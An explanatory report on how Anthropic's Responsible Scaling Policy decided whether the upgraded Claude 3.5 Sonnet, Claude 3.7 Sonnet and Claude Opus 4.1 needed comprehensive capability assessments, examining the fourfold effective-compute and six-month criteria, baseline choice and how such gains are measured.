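# How Anthropic decided whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 needed full safety testing

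## The rule for when a new Claude model needs full testing

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a public policy of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. It commits the company to testing its models for capabilities that could help cause a catastrophe, and to putting stronger safeguards in place before it trains or releases a model that has them. The first version took effect in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic writes it, applies it and makes the first judgement on whether the company has complied.

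Full testing for dangerous capabilities takes weeks of work, and Anthropic releases models often. From October 2024 to February 2026, the company therefore required it only for models "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through the full process. Outsiders can try to check how Anthropic applied this rule to three releases from that period: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 (often labelled "new" because Anthropic kept the old name), Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 of August 2025.

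### Safety levels and capability thresholds

An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered package of safeguards. Anthropic took the idea from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each package has a Deployment Standard, which guards against misuse by people with access to the model, and a Security Standard, which guards against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers, and ASL-3 security should also stop organised criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies. In October 2024 every Claude model ran under ASL-2.

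A Capability Threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards than it currently has. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sets two. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic must then apply both ASL-3 standards. A model crosses the AI research threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic must then apply at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic also tests for an earlier checkpoint, the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. It keeps cyber attacks under review but has no fixed threshold for them.

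The safeguards depend on where a model stands relative to the thresholds. Anthropic first uses a preliminary assessment to determine only whether the model needs a comprehensive one. If it does, the comprehensive assessment tests whether the model is far enough below every threshold. Staff write up the findings in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make a decision based on it. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, as the Responsible Scaling Officer.

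### What Section 3.1 requires

The rule for the preliminary assessment is in Section 3.1, which is less than a page long. Anthropic undertakes to test models routinely, existing ones as well as new ones, and to begin with a preliminary assessment. The purpose is to find out whether the model is "notably more capable" than the baseline, meaning the last model that went through a comprehensive assessment. A model counts as notably more capable if it meets "at least one" of two criteria:

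1. "The model is notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains." Anthropic defines this as a gain of 4x or more in effective compute, which expresses an improvement in performance as the factor by which the baseline's training compute would have to grow to produce it.
2. "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated." Anthropic counts this in calendar time. Finetuning is further training of an existing model, and elicitation covers whatever else gets more out of it, such as better prompts or software that lets it use tools.

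If a model is below the standard, "no further testing is necessary", but the Responsible Scaling Officer "may in their discretion determine that a comprehensive assessment is warranted" regardless of the criteria.

A model needs a comprehensive assessment if it meets at least one of the two criteria. A model with a gain of only 1.5x in effective compute but eight months of accumulated finetuning therefore needs one, as does a model with a gain of 5x after two months. To exempt a model, Anthropic has to show that it meets neither criterion, so a low compute figure alone is not enough.

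The thresholds define danger in absolute terms, while the preliminary assessment compares two models. The reasoning is roughly that if the baseline was safely below the thresholds and the new model is not much better, the new model is safely below them too. If each model's baseline were simply the previous release, a long run of small gains could take Anthropic past a threshold without a single comprehensive assessment. Section 3.1 avoids this by always using the last model that had a comprehensive assessment as the baseline, so small gains add up until they reach 4x or the six months run out.

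Under Section 3.1, the officer can order a comprehensive assessment that the criteria don't require, but cannot waive one that they do. Under a footnote elsewhere in the policy, however, Anthropic follows the judgement of the officer or the chief executive where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, and aims to clarify it in the next update. If an outsider and Jared Kaplan, the officer, read an ambiguous criterion differently, Anthropic therefore follows Kaplan's reading, even if the outsider's fits the wording better.

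### Which version applied to which model

Anthropic amended the policy twice while this rule was in force but did not change the rule itself. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (both 2025) keep Section 3.1 word for word, apart from the footnote numbers. Version 2.1 split the research threshold in two and added a weapons threshold for help to state programmes. Version 2.2 narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must protect against. These amendments affect what a comprehensive assessment has to rule out and what follows from it, but not when a model needs one.

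The effective dates come from the page on which Anthropic (2026) logs its changes to the policy.

| Version | In force from | When full testing is due | Releases at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | None |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 4x in effective compute, or six months of finetuning and elicitation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), 22 October 2024; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 |
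| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | As in 2.0 | None |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | As in 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 |

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out one week after version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect, so some of its assessment presumably began under the older, stricter testing interval. Version 3.0 ended this testing rule on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026) relies instead on Risk Reports every three to six months, with a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model.

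### From three months to six

Version 1.0 had no separate preliminary assessment. Anthropic (2023) committed to evaluating its models after every fourfold jump in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to keep track of improvements in finetuning and tools. The policy allowed for a quick first stage, such as a multiple-choice test, before more thorough testing. But that stage would have tested for dangerous knowledge directly, whereas the preliminary assessment in version 2.0 measures how much a model differs from an earlier one.

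At the time, Anthropic paired the fourfold interval between tests with a sixfold safety buffer. It wanted its warning-sign tests to trigger when a model had one sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous, a level we can call D. A model that triggered no warning would therefore be below D/6. By the next scheduled test, at four times the effective compute, it would still be below 4D/6, or two thirds of D. This left some room for training to continue while staff ran the evaluations.

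Version 2.0 kept the fourfold interval but dropped the sixfold buffer as a fixed requirement. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations could not yet support confident predictions about how large a buffer should be. This matched the company's experience, since it admitted in its review of the first year that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer. Dropping the requirement also removed the calculation that had justified the fourfold interval, and Version 2.0 contains no replacement for that calculation.

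Anthropic had a more practical reason for changing the interval from three months to six. According to the changelog, the shorter interval forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. In the same first-year review, Anthropic reported that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out, and judged that the evaluations were better for the delay because staff used the extra days to improve elicitation. Some evaluations had still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

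The missing techniques are better evidence for Anthropic's case than the three-day overrun, which would hardly justify doubling the interval. A test that fails to draw out what a model can do is worse than a later test that succeeds, because its reassuring result may be false.

Soon after the new text appeared, Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, criticised it in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) as weaker than the original. He thought the six months was fine for the time being. But he argued that when models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster, nobody should be comfortable with a developer that relies on tests from some time in the past six months and has not tested the final model before release. He conceded that testing every final model is costly, delays releases and gives companies a reason to rush.

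Anthropic's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much it loosened the rule. In a footnote to version 2.0, the company informally estimates that enhancements after the main training run multiply effective compute by about 3 a year. That is 3^(1/4), or about 1.3x, over three months and 3^(1/2), or about 1.7x, over six, a small difference on its own. But Stein-Perlman read the fourfold allowance as excluding such enhancements, and if he was right, the two multiply. A model just short of both criteria could then have nearly seven times (4 × 1.7) the effective compute of its baseline, which is more than the old buffer of six. The estimate is based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024, and Anthropic acknowledges in Section 3.1 that it has no precise way to measure these gains. Still, the longer interval and the loss of the buffer are probably best judged together.

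Stein-Perlman objected more sharply to Anthropic's promise to test models "routinely", because the section never defines how often that is. The six-month criterion covers what staff should look for in a preliminary assessment, but not when they should carry one out. He wanted a plain commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the update, replied that this made no sense to him, because Stein-Perlman had described the policy as promising a comprehensive assessment every six months and then asked for the same promise. Another participant thought the change was meant to set when evaluations start. Under the old text, they seemingly had to finish within three months of the last ones finishing, which is awkward when nobody knows in advance how long they will take. On that reading, work begins at six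 months and the assessment is finished some time later.

Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, but he could not point to a sentence that committed the company to it. In his example, "routinely" means every two months. Staff make a preliminary assessment at 5.5 months, find that six months have not yet passed, and check again at 7.5 months. By then they have followed the text without starting the comprehensive assessment.

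The example is a sound objection to Section 3.1 alone, but a weaker one to the policy as a whole. Section 3.2 sets a target of finishing the tests and making the decision about a month after the model reaches the "notably more capable" standard, and a company that first looked at 7.5 months would already have missed it. But the target is qualified by "ideally", so missing it breaks no firm commitment. Stein-Perlman was right about the literal wording, and the employee was probably right about what Anthropic meant to do. Their disagreement matters to anyone checking a particular release, because someone who had helped with the update and an attentive outsider could not agree on whether a short passage contained a deadline. Anthropic did not change the passage in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

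### What a model avoids by falling below the standard

A comprehensive assessment takes a lot of work. Under Section 3.2, Anthropic must first map the threats, which means making a compelling case that it has identified the most likely and most serious ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that it has left no substantial threat untested. It must then run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that a poor score reflects the model's abilities rather than a badly built test.

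The elicitation requirement is the most demanding in practice. Staff have to assume that attackers may steal the weights or get around the model's refusals, so they test versions without the safety training that could hide a capability. At a minimum, they finetune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Finally, they informally forecast how much additional training and better elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of testing.

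Section 3.2 requires strong evidence, but it does not name two further tests that people familiar with AI safety testing would expect, human uplift trials and expert red-teaming. In an uplift trial, some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and the difference between the groups shows what the model adds. In expert red-teaming, specialists in a field such as virology probe the model for dangerous assistance. Appendix C of the same policy assesses the weapons threshold by comparing what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It is hard to see how Anthropic could give strong evidence on that comparison for a capable model without people taking part in the tests. Uplift trials and red-teaming are therefore the natural ways to meet the requirement, but Anthropic still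 chooses which tests to run.

The reporting requirements are less open to interpretation. After a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic must write a Capability Report arguing that the model is far enough from each threshold. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide to deploy, they must first share the decision, the report and any feedback on it with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Stein-Perlman thought this procedure was weak because two executives make the final decision, and he would have preferred strong third-party auditing. The policy does provide for an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year.

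If a model falls below the standard, Section 3.1 does not require any of this, though Anthropic may still test the model, write a report and brief the board. *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, a commentary on the August 2025 release, says that the testing was optional because Anthropic found the model not notably more capable. It says the same of the system card, the public document that describes a model and its safety tests. This is slightly overstated, because the ASL-2 Deployment Standard calls for such a document for "significant new models", although the policy does not define "significant".

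Perhaps the most important asymmetry is in how doubt is treated. In a comprehensive assessment, if Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it. It must then apply ASL-3 safeguards and do a further assessment to check that ASL-4 is unnecessary. Section 3.1 has no equivalent instruction for cases where the effective-compute figure is too uncertain to call, or where the start of the six months is open to argument. Only the officer's discretion pushes a doubtful case towards more testing, so the outcome depends heavily on how Anthropic measures effective compute and counts the six months.

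### The questions to ask, in order

Anyone who wants to check one of these decisions can go through six questions.

1. **Which version of the policy applied?** The release date settles this. For all three models the wording of Section 3.1 is identical, though the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet arrived so soon after the change that the old three-month interval is still relevant to its history.
2. **What was the baseline?** This has to be the last model that went through a comprehensive assessment, which need not be the previous release or the model with the most similar name. A mistake here spoils the next two answers.
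3. **Was the compute criterion met?** The answer should be a figure to set against 4x, together with the tests behind it. If the gain was 4x or more, Anthropic owed the model a comprehensive assessment and the fourth question cannot change that.
4. **Was the six-month criterion met?** This needs a start date and an end date. A low answer to the third question does not make it unnecessary.
5. **Did the Responsible Scaling Officer use the discretion to order an assessment anyway?** If so, Anthropic had to carry one out even for a model that met neither criterion. Tests that staff ran by choice, without such an order, are a different matter: they may have been just as good, but the rule did not require them.
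6. **What did Anthropic publish?** The policy promises summaries of Capability Reports when a model is deployed, and makes no matching promise for preliminary assessments. An exempt model may therefore leave an outsider with very little from which to answer questions two to five.

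## Measuring a fourfold gain in effective compute

The compute criterion depends only on the gain in effective compute, with a threshold of 4x. To check that gain, an outsider has to know what it measures and how Anthropic could have calculated it.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). More compute generally makes a model better, and so do better algorithms. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a curve of capability against compute. A better algorithm shifts the curve to the left, because the developer needs less compute to reach each level of capability. Effective compute combines both kinds of progress in one measure. A developer that doubles its training compute and finds an algorithm that halves the compute needed for any given result has raised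 its effective compute fourfold.

In a footnote to Section 3.1, Anthropic defines K as the factor by which the baseline's training compute would have to grow to match the improvement in performance "from a pretrained model on relevant task(s)". Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text before the developer finetunes it. Anthropic plans to track the metric during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, but the policy doesn't specify the datasets or the weights. Anthropic calls the method an open research question and says it may switch to a similar metric later.

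Because K measures performance, it can differ a lot from the ratio of raw compute. Suppose a developer wants a model that is cheaper to run, so it trains one with a third as many parameters as an earlier model on nine times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so it triples. Yet the smaller model may perform only about as well as the bigger one, in which case effective compute has not increased.

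### A worked example with invented numbers

The policy does not explain how to do the calculation, but Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes researchers' standard method for a similar one. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. Take several models that share a training recipe but used different amounts of compute, and give them the same test. Say they used 1, 4 and 16 units of compute and scored 20%, 33% and 50%. The 16-unit model is the baseline. An S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) fits these scores, with each fourfold increase in compute doubling the odds of a correct answer.
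2. Give the new model the test. It scores 60%, which means odds of 1.5 to 1, against even odds for the baseline.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches 60%. The odds grow with the square root of compute, so 1.5 times the odds takes 1.5² = 2.25 times the compute, or 36 units.
4. Divide by the baseline's 16 units. The gain is 2.25x, and the model does not meet the compute criterion. It would have needed a score of about 67%.

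The result can be calculated without knowing how much compute went into the new model. It depends only on the model's score and the curve, so anything that affects either one also affects the result.

The choice of tests matters most. Suppose the 60% came from a science test, and the new model also scored 75% on a coding test with the same curve, which alone would imply a 9x gain. If the tester weights the two tests equally, the combined score is 67.5% and the gain is 4.3x, so Anthropic must do a comprehensive assessment. If science counts for three quarters, the combined score falls to about 64% and the gain to 3.1x, so no assessment is required. A tester who sets the weights after seeing the scores can therefore decide whether the model needs an assessment.

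Even a single test is noisy. If a model scores 60% on 200 questions, the 95% range due to chance is about 53% to 67%. On the invented curve, that range corresponds to gains of 1.3x to 4.1x, so a tester who reported 2.25x could not rule out 4x.

Saturated tests, on which models already score close to the maximum, measure the gain less well. If the baseline scores 95%, a fourfold gain lifts the score only to 97.4%, or about five more correct answers in 200. If the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly gets 97%, which is too low to show a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain also changes the score very little on a test that is far too hard.

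One remedy is to combine many benchmarks (standard tests) of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, fitted so that a sigmoid of α(C − D) predicts the model's score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50% on it. Harder benchmarks can then distinguish between models that score near the maximum on easier ones.

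The method assumes that a single number captures a model's ability, but Claude models fit that assumption imperfectly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves working out where a photograph was taken. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code than for images. The weight Anthropic gives to coding in its mix could therefore make a real difference to the gain it reports for a Claude model.

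Converting capability back into compute introduces another error. In the same paper, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, C = k log F + b, where F is the compute and k is the rise in capability for each unit increase in log F. The gain in effective compute from a rise of ΔC is then exp(ΔC/k). Ho and colleagues could estimate k for only three model families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, and got 0.20, 0.18 and 0.12. A rise of 0.25 on their capability scale is a gain of 3.5x with the highest of these values, 4.0x with the middle one and 8x with the lowest. Anthropic presumably knows k for its own models much better than outsiders do, but the gain depends exponentially on 1/k, so even a modest error in k can move a model across the fourfold threshold.

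### Whether later training counts

It is harder to decide which version of the model to put on the curve. A developer can upgrade a model without pretraining a new one, by finetuning the old pretrained model further or with better methods. On a narrow reading of the footnote, Anthropic compares pretrained models, so such an upgrade scores about 1x however much the product has improved. On a broad reading, Anthropic compares the finished models' scores, so the whole improvement counts.

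The most obvious evidence for the narrow reading is the word "pretrained" and the plan to track the metric during pretraining. Section 3.1 also supports it. Anthropic gives finetuning and elicitation a separate criterion and measures them by elapsed time because it says it has no more precise metric for them yet, but it would have one if the compute figure already included them. In the changelog, Anthropic pairs the fourfold gain with six months of "accumulated post-training enhancements", which suggests that the two cover different things. Anthropic also uses effective compute to decide when to pause the training of a new model that may match one requiring ASL-3 security, and that model is still in pretraining when it is measured. Stein-Perlman reads the metric the same way. When he quoted the changelog in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, he inserted "excluding post-training" after the 4x.

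The broad reading relies first on the criterion's wording, which refers to the performance of "the model". The model that Anthropic releases, and that people could misuse, is the finished one. Anthropic also undertakes to assess existing models, whose pretraining is over. Stronger evidence comes from an appendix, where Anthropic includes a factor for post-training enhancements in its estimate of the growth of "effective training compute". That is not quite the defined term, but it would be odd for a policy to count post-training in one and exclude it from the other without comment.

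The history of the definition can support either side of the question of whether finetuning counts towards effective compute. In version 1.0, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without improvements to "pretraining or fine-tuning techniques", so finetuning plainly counted. Anthropic measured this by how model capabilities scale, for instance by the error a model makes when it predicts unseen text. The definition in version 2.0 does not mention finetuning. Either Anthropic narrowed the concept on purpose, or it rewrote a footnote without meaning to change much. The changelog entry on the testing interval does not mention a narrower metric, which slightly favours the second explanation.

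Two other arguments for the broad reading are weak. The first is that Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) paraphrases the criterion as the model being notably more capable on automated tests, without mentioning pretraining. But the main text of Section 3.1 doesn't mention pretraining either. The second is that "from a pretrained model" could mean an improvement that starts from a pretrained model, which would let later training count. The phrase more naturally means an improvement that a pretrained model shows.

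The narrow reading probably fits the wording better, because it gives "pretrained" a purpose and explains why Anthropic needed the six-month criterion. That criterion would still be useful under the broad reading, though, since better prompts and tools can keep making an old model more capable without a new release to test. The narrow reading also has a consequence that is hard to defend. If two months of finetuning doubled a model's score on a dangerous-capability test, the model would count as no more performant than its baseline, and the six-month criterion would lead to full testing only four months later.

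Anthropic follows its own officer's judgement where the text is ambiguous, so an outsider cannot determine from the text alone which reading it uses. But if Anthropic publishes a gain well above 1x for an upgrade that it attributes wholly to later training, that would show it must have used the broad reading.

### Compute-equivalent gains

Researchers can roughly measure improvements from later training, and Anthropic's footnotes to Section 3.1 link to a paper that does so. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews "post-training enhancements", which include tools such as a web browser, better prompts, software that organises the model's work (scaffolding), ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for finetuning.

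They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. They tested a model trained with compute C, added the enhancement and tested the model again. They then estimated C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the improved score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, which is essentially Anthropic's K on the broad reading.

Davidson and colleagues mostly searched published results for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a bigger model without it, and they ran no experiments of their own. In such a case, the ratio of the two models' training compute gives a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement. In one case a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each maths problem and submitted the one that a finetuned checker rated highest. It beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to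 train, so the gain was more than 26x.

Most of the enhancements gave estimated gains above 5x, and many above 20x, while finetuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Taken at face value, most of them would exceed Anthropic's 4x threshold on their own. But these gains were measured on tests that suited the enhancements, and they vary enormously from one test to another. Toolformer, a model finetuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained more than 20x on maths and factual knowledge but nothing significant on translation, although one of its tools was a translator. Finetuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers gave the model Minerva about 5x on a test of easier maths problems and about 1,700x on a harder one, though Davidson and colleagues thought some of their estimates for Minerva were implausibly high. A narrow enhancement would show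 a far smaller gain on a weighted mix of coding and science tests than on its best test.

Davidson and colleagues also explain why a very high figure may be a poor measure of the enhancement. If extra training compute barely helps on a test, even a small improvement is equivalent to a vast increase in compute. Inventors of a technique also tend to publish the tests on which it does best. And the ratio is meaningless for tasks that a model cannot do at all without the enhancement, as with many that require it to run code or browse the web. They had little confidence in any single estimate but more in the overall pattern.

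In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gain from reasoning training, the largest change in post-training since that review. This additional training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI fitted a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and found that the reasoning model o1 had a gain of about 9x over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on a set of PhD-level science questions. The additional training most likely added less than 20% to the compute. Epoch AI put the gain from the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x, assuming the later model is the earlier one plus reasoning training.

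That range is too wide to show whether a gain reaches 4x. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because reasoning models improve in part by writing more before they answer. With extended thinking, about half of the Claude gain came from the longer answers and half from the training. On the broad reading, a tester therefore also has to decide in advance how long the model may think. The improvement is also uneven, with about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showing essentially none.

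Anthropic's reason for using the calendar was the lack of a metric, yet it linked to a paper that contains one and that came out ten months before version 2.0. Anthropic probably meant that no metric was reliable enough to base a decision on, and the paper's caveats support that. But the dependence on the choice of tests, the saturated benchmarks and the uncertain curve also affect effective compute, which Anthropic does use to make a decision.

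Anthropic is also better placed to measure the gains than Davidson and colleagues were. They recommended controlled experiments within one family of models, on tests chosen in advance, and a developer with its own models of several sizes can run such experiments. The lack of a precise metric is a good reason to keep a calendar limit as a backstop, but a weaker reason to leave post-training out of the compute figure.

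### How long a fourfold gain takes

In the same appendix, Anthropic estimates how fast the field's leading models improved between about 2018 and May 2024. It multiplies three yearly rates to get about 35x a year: 4.2x from more training compute, 2.8x from better algorithms and the informal 3x from post-training enhancements. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a fourfold gain takes 12 × ln 4 / ln g months.

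| What counts towards the gain | Growth per year | Months to reach 4x |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, algorithms and post-training | 35x | 4.7 |
| Compute and algorithms | 11.8x | 6.7 |
| Algorithms and post-training | 8.4x | 7.8 |
| Post-training alone | 3x | 15.1 |

On these averages, a developer meets the compute criterion more than a month before the six-month one if everything counts, including post-training. If post-training does not count, the developer meets the six-month criterion first, by about three weeks.

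For an upgrade that comes wholly from later training, the dispute would make little practical difference at the average pace of improvement. Such a model would need 15 months to reach 4x, and the six-month rule would require an assessment before then. To reach 4x within six months, post-training would have to improve at 16x a year (4 × 4). But progress can be uneven, and if Epoch AI's central estimate is roughly right, reasoning training delivered more than a fourfold gain in one step. The broad reading matters in such cases because, under the narrow one, a large improvement could go without a comprehensive assessment until six months had passed.

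The post-training rate is the least certain of the three, and Stein-Perlman suspected that it was too high. At 2x a year, a fourfold gain from post-training alone would take two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) still uses Anthropic's 3x a year, but notes that nearly all the enhancements researchers had studied dated from 2022 and 2023, which leaves little history for calculating a trend.

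The 2.8x for algorithms has better support. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and corresponds to halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months. But a single multiplier can mislead, because the same improvement may give a larger gain in a bigger model. In that study, a better balance between model size and amount of training text (the Chinchilla scaling laws) gave a 1.75x gain at the scale of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a 4x gain at the scale of PaLM, a far larger one from Google. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, so any single multiplier holds only at a stated scale. A 4x figure from Anthropic would also need a stated scale.

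Newer estimates of the algorithmic rate spread widely:

- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review revised in February 2026, quotes three that lie between roughly 3x and 4x a year, among them a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x, alongside growth in training compute of about 5x.
- Ho and colleagues arrive at 6x, with a range from 1x to 50x that comes largely from the uncertain slope k.
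- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has by far the highest figure. It tracks the least compute with which any model has yet reached a given level of capability, and finds that this halves every two months.

The figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* imply that compute and algorithms together increase effective compute by 10x to 30x a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain takes between five and seven months, even without counting gains from post-training. At MIRI's rate, algorithms alone would produce a fourfold gain in about four months. The newer figures therefore give some reason to think that a fourfold gain comes sooner than Anthropic's estimates imply, and no reason to think it takes longer.

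These rates are averages for the field, and none of them measures a Claude model. Growth of 35x a year is about 3.3x over four months, but a particular upgrade could gain 1.5x or 8x in that time without contradicting the average. An outsider can use the rates to judge whether a figure from Anthropic would be surprising, but needs the tests on the model itself to judge whether it is right.

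## Choosing the comparison model and counting six months

The baseline for both criteria is the last model that went through a comprehensive assessment. To find it, an outsider has to work backwards through the releases to the most recent one for which staff completed the full process, including the Capability Report.

A lightly tested model doesn't qualify. The strongest model also doesn't qualify if a weaker one went through the full process after it, because "last" refers to the order of the assessments.

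Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, then releases an upgrade every seven weeks, each with 1.6x the effective compute of the one before. If A stays the baseline, the gain is 1.6x for model B, 2.6x for C and 4.1x for D, so D needs a comprehensive assessment 21 weeks after A. If the developer instead runs a short set of tests on each upgrade and then makes that upgrade the new baseline, every comparison shows a gain of 1.6x over seven weeks, and no model ever needs a comprehensive assessment. After eight upgrades, in just over a year, the newest model has about 43x (1.6^8) the effective compute of A, the last fully tested model.

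The short tests might be very good, and the developer could legitimately reset the baseline by completing the rest of the process. But if it considers the tests too light to need a Capability Report, it contradicts itself by treating them as thorough enough to replace the baseline.

In May 2024, Anthropic wrote in *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that it tested frontier models that had reached 4x the compute of "our most recently tested model". Taken literally, this meant any tested model could serve as the comparison. Version 2.0 is stricter, but the transition to it was a problem because no model had yet undergone anything called a comprehensive assessment.

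The nearest equivalent under version 1.0 is the full evaluation protocol. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* of June 2024 reports that the company had run that protocol on Claude 3 Opus, its previous top model. It adds that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not trigger the protocol, though staff still ran a range of safety tests. Yet in October 2024 Anthropic referred readers to its overviews of both models for information about "past capability assessments". Claude 3 Opus is more likely the baseline for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it could also be the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

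### When the six months begin

The six-month criterion has no stated starting date. The count presumably starts around the baseline's assessment, because the new model is compared with the baseline. But an assessment takes weeks, and the baseline model may be released before or after it ends.

One option is to count from the day staff saved the snapshot of the model that they later tested. The snapshot doesn't include any later finetuning, so the six months would cover all of it. The count may run slightly long for elicitation, since testers can use prompts and tools developed after the snapshot, but that error leads to earlier testing.

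Counting from the end of the assessment is tidier because the executives' decision has a definite date, but a slow assessment then delays the next one. If staff take three months to assess a snapshot and only then start counting the six months, nine months of finetuning can accumulate before the next comprehensive assessment is due.

The release date is often the only date that outsiders know, but it has the least support in the policy. Anthropic doesn't mention release in Section 3.1, and elsewhere in the policy it allows for assessing models that it doesn't deploy publicly.

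In Section 3.2, Anthropic asks staff to forecast how much test results will improve "between the time of testing and the next expected round of comprehensive testing". According to a footnote, the forecast should cover how the model will perform on the same tasks when that next round begins. The six-month criterion is meant to limit the same gap, so the six months probably run from one round of testing to the start of the next. However, this is an inference from a neighbouring section, and a round of testing takes more than one day.

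### Whose improvements count

It is also unclear what has to accumulate. It could be the finetuning that went into one model, or everything the company has learned about finetuning and elicitation since the last comprehensive assessment.

Suppose staff assess model A in January. In May they finish pretraining model B, which has a 2x gain in effective compute, then finetune it for two months and release it in August. If only B's own finetuning counts, the total is two months and B needs no comprehensive assessment. If progress in the company's methods since January counts, the total is seven months and B needs one. Under the first reading, a company that often pretrains new models could keep every model under six months, and only the compute criterion would eventually require a comprehensive assessment.

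The single-model reading has some support. "Six months' worth" sounds like an amount of work, and the preliminary assessment is meant to determine whether "the model" is notably more capable.

The evidence for the company-wide reading is stronger. Anthropic includes better prompting and agent scaffolding among the methods that accumulate, and both can improve without any change to the model. It also commits to assessing existing models as needed, and a model that nobody has finetuned further can become more capable in use only if the methods around it improve. In version 1.0, Anthropic set the three-month interval "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements", which describes a regular check on progress in general. *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* shows the company applying the interval that way, by re-testing its most capable model every three months.

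Calendar time also makes more sense on this reading. It is a crude but usable measure of a company's progress, and staff wouldn't need it for a single model because they could look up how long they had finetuned it. Its weakness is that the pace of progress varies. If a breakthrough produced a year's normal progress in three months, the criterion would still not require an assessment for another three months.

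### What the release dates can settle

Without the dates of snapshots and assessments, an outsider has to start from release dates. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* dates the addenda for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 20 June and 22 October 2024, and *Timeline of Claude*, a wiki, dates the launch of Claude 3 to 4 March 2024. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME the launch of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), gives the date for its successor.

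The last column of the table gives the latest starting date that would make the count reach six months by the new model's release.

| New model | Possible baseline | Days between releases | Six months reached if the count began by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | 124 | 22 April 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), 22 October 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, 4 March 2024 | 232 | 22 April 2024 |
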